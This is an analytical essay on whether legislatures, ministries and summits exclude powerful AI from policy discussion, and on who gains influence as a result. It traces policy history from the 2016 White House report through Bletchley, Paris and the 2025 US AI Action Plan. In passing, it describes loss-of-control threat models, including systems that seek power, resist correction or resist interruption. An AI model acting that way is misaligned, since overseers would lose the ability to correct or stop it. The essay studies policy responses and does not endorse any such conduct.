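# Is powerful AI excluded from mainstream policy discussion, and who gains influence if it is?

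## The two claims and how to test them

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive work. People have argued for years about when companies might build it and how dangerous it would be. A separate argument is about how much attention it gets in policy forums such as legislatures, ministries, summits, international bodies and established think tanks. Some writers believe that these forums have set powerful AI aside and that the people who run them will lose influence as a result. Others reply that the prospect of powerful AI has already had far too much attention, to the benefit of the companies building AI.

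The first group makes two claims. The exclusion claim is that policy forums leave powerful AI out of their discussions and plans. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned early on that institutions might fail to assess and address extreme risks from AI because people find them hard to talk about. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, says more bluntly that people in AI policy often treat loss of control over AI systems as speculation close to science fiction. The influence claim is that exclusion will change who has a say in policy, with established experts and officials losing influence.

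Either claim can be true without the other. If almost every official ignores powerful AI and it arrives anyway, the same people may go on running the same forums, because being wrong together tends to damage reputations less than being wrong alone. Following the majority for this reason is called reputational herding. Alternatively, a parliament could hold monthly hearings on powerful AI, legislate with care, and still lose influence because a few companies own the systems.

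### Powerful AI, AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and some official texts don't include one. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, orders the Pentagon to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

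Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The term "powerful AI" covers superintelligence, and also AGI when AGI is defined as expert-level AI. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters in practice because a labor ministry could plan for AGI as a shock to employment without ever considering superintelligence.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".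 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many such definitions and grades cases by the severity of their consequences and how hard the cases are to interrupt. It calls a mild, easily interrupted case a "deviation", a severe case that people can still interrupt "bounded" loss of control, and a severe case that they cannot interrupt "strict" loss of control.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active cases that most concern its authors, a system seeks power and resists correction. In passive cases, people hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so or because they trust its judgment. Passive loss of control makes the two claims slightly harder to separate, since officials who hand their decisions to AI have given up influence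 whether or not any forum discussed it first.

All this makes the phrase awkward to search for. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and a chatbot that gets past a guardrail technically qualifies. Most such events are nowhere near an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

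### Whose influence, and what kind

Established elites are people whose office, expertise or reputation already gives them a say in policy. They include ministers, legislators, senior civil servants, professors who testify before committees and the heads of well-known think tanks. Influence can shift within this group, for example from ministers to professors. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden's AI debate after the release of ChatGPT, found support for the view that an academic elite was leading the debate rather than a political one.

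The heads of the largest AI companies now have a say in policy too. But counting them as established elites would make the influence claim very hard to test, because they are among the people who might gain influence. The term "established elites" works better if it covers only people whose standing does not come from building AI.

The influence claim uses "influence" in its ordinary sense, which covers three ways of getting someone to comply. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) separated these in *Decisions and Nondecisions* as power, influence and authority. Power works through the threat of sanctions. Influence, in their narrow sense, changes someone's course without a threat. Authority exists when people comply because they find a demand reasonable by their own values and believe that its source could give reasons for it.

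An expert adviser is more exposed than a minister who controls a budget, because the minister keeps that power even after a bad forecast, while the adviser has mostly authority. Bachrach and Baratz call authority "false" when the reasons people assume are behind it do not exist. An adviser who dismissed powerful AI without argument would turn out to have false authority if somebody later asked why.

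### Exclusion and considered rejection

Exclusion can mean that people don't discuss a scenario, dismiss it without argument, or acknowledge it but don't let it affect any decision. Considered rejection, which is setting a scenario aside after weighing the arguments for it, is not exclusion.

A hypothetical labor ministry is writing a ten-year strategy on AI and jobs. Its main commitment is 40,000 retraining places a year for office clerks who want to become data analysts.

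- **Absent.** The drafters project today's AI tools forward with modest improvements. Nowhere do they raise the possibility that machines could soon do the analysts' work as well.
- **Dismissed without argument.** The minister's foreword promises that the government will not be distracted by science fiction. No reason follows.
- **Acknowledged without effect.** The drafters add a two-page box on AGI, accurate and well sourced, citing experts who expect it within the decade. The 40,000 places, the budget and the review dates stay as they were. An editor could delete the box without having to change another line.
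- **Considered rejection.** An annex sets out the forecasts and explains why the ministry's economists doubt them: firms adopt new tools slowly, and the law still wants a human to sign off. They put the chance of wide automation of analysts' work within ten years at 10 percent, conclude that the retraining is worth its cost even so, and name a drop in junior hiring as the sign that would make them reopen the question.

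All four versions fund the same program, so an outsider cannot tell from the budget which one the ministry wrote. The outsider has to look at the reasons, which may not be published. Officials might have debated the scenario in private and then published the version that never mentions it. Rejecting a scenario after considering it is not exclusion, even if the rejection is wrong. The economists, for example, may have misjudged how quickly firms adopt AI. How much argument counts as consideration is a judgment call, but one sentence citing a serious outside review is probably enough.

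People who agree that exclusion is happening can still disagree about its form. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA and briefs officials in Europe, argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026) that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He means "absence of the conversation itself", not disagreement after consideration. He also reports an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks that policymakers have heard of AGI and choose to dismiss it, partly because they hear the term as an American imperialist construct. Segerie's view implies that more briefings should help, while Ball's implies that much depends on who gives them.

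### How issues stay off an agenda

Agenda-setting is the process that determines which issues receive official attention. Bachrach and Baratz thought that scholars of local politics were missing much of it because they studied only actual decisions. They proposed also looking for "nondecision-making", which occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force keep a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. A cabinet that debates an AI bill and shelves it has decided not to act. It is nondecision-making if the cabinet never debates a bill because its members all sense that the subject is not for serious people.

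Their example comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and few professionals held leading posts. They therefore kept their complaints to themselves, so nobody had to reject them.

Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a researcher cannot observe a non-event, but replied that the researcher can still observe the latent issue and the bias that works against it. For powerful AI, that would mean finding officials who wanted to raise the subject and held back. Bachrach and Baratz also expected that if someone forces such an issue into the open, its opponents are likely to turn the same bias against that person directly and consciously.

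The concept fits powerful AI only in part, because it presupposes that somebody holds a grievance. If Segerie is right that most officials have never heard the argument, much of the silence can be explained without suppression. Bachrach and Baratz are also not quite consistent about intent. Early in the paper they describe people "manipulating" a community's values and procedures, but their later definition doesn't require anyone to do so deliberately. They also allow that Springdale's leaders may have sustained the bias unconsciously. The version that doesn't require intent is much easier to support with evidence.

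Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe John Kingdon's 1984 theory as an account of the gap between a policymaker's attention to a problem and the adoption of a meaningful solution. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop inside and outside government, and politics, which shifts with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue gets onto the agenda when the three meet, during brief openings he called policy windows. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress the role of policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and money in tying their preferred solution to a problem already under discussion.

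On this theory, a forum can acknowledge powerful AI and do nothing about it in good faith, for example because nobody has brought it a proposal it could adopt or because an election is three months away. Kingdon also defines an agenda strictly, as the list of subjects to which officials and those close to them "are paying some serious attention" (quoted in *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health*). The labor ministry's box on AGI might not meet that definition.

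The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can take in public without seeming extreme. Joe Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, devised the concept to answer donors who asked why they should fund an organization that cannot pass laws. He argued that politicians can enact only what the public will tolerate, and that a think tank can change what the public will tolerate. The Mackinac Center defines the window by what politicians can support without jeopardizing re-election, whatever they personally prefer. Legislators may well, then, sound less worried about AI in public than they are in private. The theory explains less about civil servants and summit organizers, who don't face voters but do have reputations to protect.

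### Two scales of awareness

Segerie proposed a four-level scale for how far an individual policymaker has moved toward acting on existential risk from AI. A reader suggested an eight-level version in the comments, and Segerie endorsed it. The two scales line up roughly as follows.

| Eight-level version | Meaning | Nearest level on Segerie's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Clueless | Not aware of existential risk from AI | Below 0 |
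| 1 Uninterested | Knows the concept, but not that serious people think it a big problem | Below 0 |
| 2 Interested | Knows that serious people think it a big problem | 0 Aware |
| 3 Privately concerned | Agrees in private | 1 Convinced |
| 4 Publicly concerned | Has said so on the record | 1 Convinced |
| 5 Active | Has taken at least one step to reduce the risk | 2 Engaged |
| 6 Committed | Pushes regularly, even at significant cost | 3 Champion |
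| 7 Champion | Persuades or directs other politicians | No equivalent |

Segerie's level 0 already requires some knowledge, and he reports that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below it. The reader's longer scale includes those policymakers. It also separates private from public concern, which is where the Overton window should make a difference. A "champion" on Segerie's scale may be fighting alone, while one on the reader's scale has to bring other politicians along.

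Both scales track worry about existential risk, which is narrower than attention to powerful AI. An official who expects AGI by 2030 and welcomes the tax revenue might never get past level 2 on the longer scale. Someone who studied the arguments for a month and rejected them would stop at the same level as a colleague who dismissed them after reading one newspaper article, so neither scale can distinguish considered rejection from dismissal. People can also skip levels. A legislator who votes for an AI safety clause because it is part of a bigger bill has arguably taken a step without being concerned.

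### What would count against each claim

Mentions are the easiest thing to count, but the result depends heavily on the method. An exact-word search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation found "takeover" once, while a reader using an AI model found 108 submissions that raised loss of control or similar concerns. Even a correct count shows only that a subject came up. DeLeo and colleagues had the same problem in their own field. Only 334 of the 3,459 articles that cited work on Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022 passed their test for actually applying it.

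Testing claims about what people believe requires anonymous surveys, private interviews or inference from conduct. When critics complained that such inference is mind-reading, Bachrach and Baratz answered that courts routinely infer intent from behavior. Much of Segerie's evidence about beliefs comes from his own meetings, and he tells readers to discount it because his think tank does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

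Decisions are the strongest evidence because they can create obligations that speeches don't. The defense act gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to set up a steering committee led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officer in the US military. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027. But this section of the act reveals little about what individual members of Congress believe, because it is a small part of a very long act. It also requires the Pentagon to plan but doesn't settle what the plan should be.

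The exclusion claim fails for a given forum if its records show people weighing powerful AI and giving reasons, or if they show laws, budgets or staffing that would have been different had powerful AI not been considered. Interviews would also count against the claim if most officials could state the case for taking powerful AI seriously and explain why they reject it. More mentions would not be enough, since acknowledgment without effect is still exclusion. This makes the claim hard to refute, because a believer can always call an effect too small. Specifying beforehand which forum and which decision would settle the matter avoids this problem. The answer may well differ between the US Congress and the United Nations.

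The influence claim can be tested by looking at who gets appointed, who testifies and whose drafts become law. Evidence against it would be that people who dismissed powerful AI kept their posts and audiences as AI advanced, or that those who took it seriously early gained nothing by it. A shift in influence would not prove the claim, because money and ownership of the technology could produce the same shift. The fairest comparison is between officials or experts of similar standing, some of whom engaged with the subject and some of whom did not. The claim also needs a date by which influence should have shifted, because otherwise its defenders can keep saying it is too early to judge for as long as established elites keep their influence.

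## 2014 to 2024, from avoided subject to summit agenda

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI far beyond human ability might escape human control. Within a year Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had voiced similar worries in public. Most policy experts in Washington were unmoved. David Atkins wrote in the *Washington Monthly* in 2015 that when anyone raised the prospect of AI with them, "eyes start to roll".

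Atkins explained this by political camp. Religious conservatives did not believe that people could create humanlike intelligence. Fiscal conservatives expected robots to enrich shareholders and cared more about this quarter's earnings than about projections 20 or 30 years out. Liberals distrusted predictions of world-changing breakthroughs and disliked the idea that technology, rather than the maneuvers of the wealthy, could threaten middle-class jobs. Unlike climate change, which suited one party, AI suited neither. This is one columnist's impression, unsupported by interviews or counts, but he describes people dismissing the subject without argument.

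Raising the subject was awkward inside the labs too. A machine-learning researcher who had worked at a large technology company recalled in 2022 that mentioning AGI safety to colleagues, even over lunch, was a faux pas. It distracted people who had other work to finish, and it was rude because it implied that work they cared about might do harm. It also lowered the speaker's status by association with an online crowd that seemed to care more about speculation than about people already suffering. Others said talk of AGI had been left slightly disreputable by the "AI winters", when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. These accounts come from people who wanted more discussion of the subject, so they are not neutral, but they describe the same profession that governments go to for advice.

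### Two government texts, 2016 and 2021

The White House asked for that advice in 2016, when it held public workshops on AI and received 161 written responses to a request for information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AGI, excerpted the responses that discussed safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

Two of the field's professional associations played the subject down. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, although it wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought superhuman AI was decades away and might never come. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful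 doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the assumption that machines can become sentient. Bostrom's institute had submitted the question of how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption when being interrupted would reduce its future reward, a research problem that does not require sentience.

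The submissions suggest that AI scientists' own associations were telling the government not to worry much. This differs from Atkins's picture of scientists "shouting from the rooftops" while policy circles ignored them.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies, largely agreed with them. Its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The council accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, and thought the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to work on existing security, privacy and safety risks while funding some research on longer-term ones.

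The council gave reasons for its rejection and described the scenario fairly, including the possibility of extinction. Its staff also asked researchers what would indicate that AGI was getting close. One answer was a housecleaning robot that could do the full range of routine chores as well as a person. Watching for such milestones was part of the job of the council's AI subcommittee.

The reasoning had weak points, though. The cover letter called AI with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and someone with that view can hardly rule out 2036. The council also relied heavily on the claim that the policies would be the same either way, but did not test it by listing the policies for each case and comparing them. For example, a government that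 thought AGI possible by 2035 might want to know who was training the largest systems, and ordinary privacy rules would not reveal that.

MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising". President Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired*, saying that AGI was still a reasonably long way off but that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks so that a later generation could see it coming. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) objected to the comparison with mobile computing that the council had reported. He suspected that officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public, but had no evidence of that.

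Five years later the British government sounded far more receptive. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend. It did not say how likely the government thought this was, or when it might happen. The next paragraph discussed deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, which ministers had to consider "here and now".

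The commitments that followed were procedural. The Office for AI would coordinate a cross-department assessment of long-term risks and look at whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would monitor AI progress more closely. Central government would work with the security services to consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue.

The UK government did slightly more than acknowledge the subject without effect. Under the deletion test from the labor ministry example, removing the passage would also have removed a task for the Office for AI. But the government's main regulatory choice, whether to leave AI to existing regulators or add rules that apply across sectors, did not depend on AGI. Judging by their stated reasons, the Americans who set the subject aside had engaged with it more closely than the British who embraced it.

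### 2023, from the press briefing to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late March 2023, Musk and hundreds of researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that the letter understated the problem, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Fox News reported in *White House responds to concerns about AI development* that he thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI under the conditions at the time was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

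On March 30 the Fox correspondent Peter Doocy read that line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that there was a "comprehensive process" in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. She pointed to the administration's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she said covered safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She thanked Doocy for "the drama", and the next reporter introduced a question about a journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious".

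The laughter is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it was a response to Doocy's deadpan delivery, and Jean-Pierre did insist that the administration was taking AI very seriously. Still, she in effect dismissed Yudkowsky's view without giving a reason to think it wrong, and no government adopted the pause.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* as a prominent expression of the existential-risk view. The statement was harder to ridicule because its signatories included people whom governments already consulted.

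By the end of the summer, heads of government were using the same vocabulary. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company chiefs, and that President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar*, adds the European Parliament.

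Some of this reached official texts. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading developers that summer applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so expectations of more powerful AI had affected what the commitments covered. However, the companies had lobbied for this limit, and they could not be penalized for breaking the commitments.

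In September 2023, the US Senate began a series of closed forums on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, including one on long-term risk in December. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* quotes that forum's opening remarks, which described a push toward AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". The remarks also asked participants to focus on specific policies to avert "potential doomsday scenarios". In May 2024, the senators who ran the forums published a roadmap that put AGI on the Senate's agenda but left the decisions to committees, which it encouraged to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and risks, and build a policy framework on the results.

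Sunak's government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, and they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among its possible causes. That phrase covers loss of control without using the exact term. A reader commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post about the text, gave the wording a B+ and noted that it did not mention AI takeover or human extinction. Diplomats had to find language that every signatory would accept, so the omission is weak evidence of what any one government believed.

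The summit's institutional results were more substantial than its wording. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, whose staff test advanced models, and the participating governments backed a scientific review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A week later, the junior technology minister Paul Scully (2023) reported to Parliament, in *Thursday 9th November 2023*, that the capabilities of powerful AI systems "will only increase". The exclusion claim fails for Bletchley, at least, because governments discussed powerful AI there and then hired people to work on it.

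A House of Lords committee also considered catastrophic risks from AI before concluding in early 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones but did not rule them out, and it worried about the lack of early-warning indicators.

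### Did the subject crowd out present harms?

The peers' warning about distraction was already familiar. Before ChatGPT, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had worried that vivid stories about superintelligence drew attention away from pressing current issues. In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) divided the debate into "doomsayers" worried about extinction, "reformers" worried about present injustice, and "warriors" worried about national security. They sided mostly with the reformers and warned against letting nightmare scenarios "strategically distract" from immediate concerns. They also wrote that a civilization should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

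O'Shaughnessy made the case in more detail. He conceded that policymakers could in theory handle both sets of risks, but argued that attention and political capital are limited. His main evidence was the voluntary commitments, which did not hold companies responsible for the reliability of products they were already selling. He also cited the congressional testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed licensing for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that belief in imminent superintelligence could justify drastic measures, such as harsher export controls on China. Finally, he argued that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions to bodies like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil-rights groups are not represented.

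He doubted that superintelligence was near, partly because he expected the rising cost of training to be hard to sustain. Spending and capabilities have risen steeply since. But his argument about attention does not depend on that forecast, because even a correct warning can take up a committee's time.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), all three of Schumer's main lieutenants on AI legislation had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law permits the arrangement. Critics in Politico's report feared that the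 fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now. Some critics went further, arguing that talk of powerful AI served the companies generally.

The reporting showed that fellows had access to Congress, but it did not identify a bill on bias or privacy that failed because a fellow had turned a senator's attention elsewhere. For comparison, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Still, the fellowships suggest that Congress's interest in powerful AI depended partly on outside money, which complicates any claim that officials took up the subject unprompted.

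One version of the objection is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that the hype distracts from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step. A simpler explanation of the first step is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract investment, somebody would still have to show that the investment drew effort away from present harms.

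Hoes and Gilardi tested a different link, between news coverage and public concern. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

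The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

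One result from the May study pointed the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June study found a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45). These figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's. However, the June study was not an exact repeat, because its sample had no Britons and its participants rated every statement rather than one per category, as in May.

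The experiments are evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or job losses, but they cannot show how officials divide their attention. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time for six hearings has to leave something out. The participants were also members of the public who saw five headlines once, and nobody was lobbying them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

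A better test would be to count hearings, staff and bills on present harms before and after 2023. One prominent case, Biden's executive order on AI, gives the objection little support. The order, which he signed two days before Bletchley, combined reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models with sections on workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

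On September 17, 2024, former AI company insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the biggest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI, which the leading companies were treating as "an entirely serious goal". William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI might be as little as three years away. He also said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

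Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and cited predictions that it would arrive in one to three years. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said that these witnesses had less of a vested interest than company executives in painting a rosy picture. Blumenthal had earlier had a fellow from OpenAI, which will make some readers suspicious of his change of view, but nothing in the reporting connects the fellow to the hearing. Lazzaro did not list Hawley among the senators with such a fellow.

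An essay in TIME the following month argued that policymakers in Washington had "mostly dismissed" AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor, and that they needed to take it seriously. After Bletchley and the Senate forums, this was too strong as a description of what officials discussed, but it was closer to the truth about law, since the United States still had almost no binding oversight of the companies trying to build AGI. The essay called for government access to information about the most powerful systems and for mandatory security against theft, which it described as sensible even if AGI never arrived. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council had used much the same argument, that the same policies made sense either way, to conclude that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

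## 2025, when official statements and private views diverged

In February 2025, four months after that essay, governments met in Paris for the summit that was supposed to continue Bletchley's work. At an interim summit in Seoul the previous May, they had agreed to work out when the risks from the most advanced models would count as severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for Paris.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include jobs, culture and AI for public benefit. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a January 30 draft of the closing statement. The drafters praised the two earlier summits but did not mention the thresholds. Governments later signed much the same text.

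In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at the summit "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city and discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

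Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of present harms "notably muted". If talk of extreme risks had been crowding out bias and privacy, those subjects should have received more attention when that talk stopped. Investment seems to have received it instead. President Macron announced €109 billion in private money for French AI, and Sam Altman told Axios that the Paris summit had "very different energy" from its predecessors (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). One summit is a weak test, though, because the hosts wanted to attract investors anyway.

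Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The January 2025 edition of the safety report partly supported her, since it found broad agreement that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. But it also found that experts disagreed about the next several years, a period her point about evidence did not address. The summit's organizers gave delegates little chance to examine the evidence for themselves.

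Some people welcomed the change. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that policymakers had been embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them completely, so they adopted "AI safety", a term broad enough to cover both those fears and ordinary security problems. If that is right, the participants at Bletchley agreed less than they appeared to, and some officials in 2023 sounded more worried than they were.

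### What Vance said

On the summit's second day, US Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). A better-known line from the speech, also printed in The Spectator's *Read*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

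His remarks about work bear more directly on powerful AI. He said that AI "will never replace human beings", and that its most immediate applications, from law to medicine, almost all supplement people's work. The second statement is about the products of 2025 and does not support the first. He gave no argument for dismissing the prospect of AI that matches human experts.

Vance took a less certain position in an interview with the *New York Times* that May than he had in Paris. He mentioned that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

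The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain, at least, was therefore objecting partly that the statement covered too little.

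### Britain renames its institute

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* treated the name change as part of the same demotion of safety.

On powerful AI, Kyle's own statements do not support that reading. In the UK Government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". The release listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech. Loss of control was not on the list. Ten days later, however, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), cited the International AI Safety Report's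 warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said Britain must not ignore such risks and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him elsewhere as saying that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic".

People who worked on present harms had the most reason to object. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

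The renaming is therefore a poor example of exclusion. Kyle dropped a word that had become awkward in Washington but kept staff who study loss of control. In October the head of MI5, the domestic security service, also raised the subject, warning of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. A House of Lords Library briefing for peers quotes the warning.

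### The US AI Action Plan

In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of its three signatories. The terms AGI, superintelligence and loss of control do not appear in the plan.

Several of its measures would still help against loss of control. The signatories acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack because, they said, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. They also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety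 Institute, to test leading models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Intelligence agencies would collect information on advanced AI projects abroad.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the sections on testing, interpretability and incident response, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. He and others who worried about advanced AI could support much of the plan without agreeing with the White House about where AI was heading.

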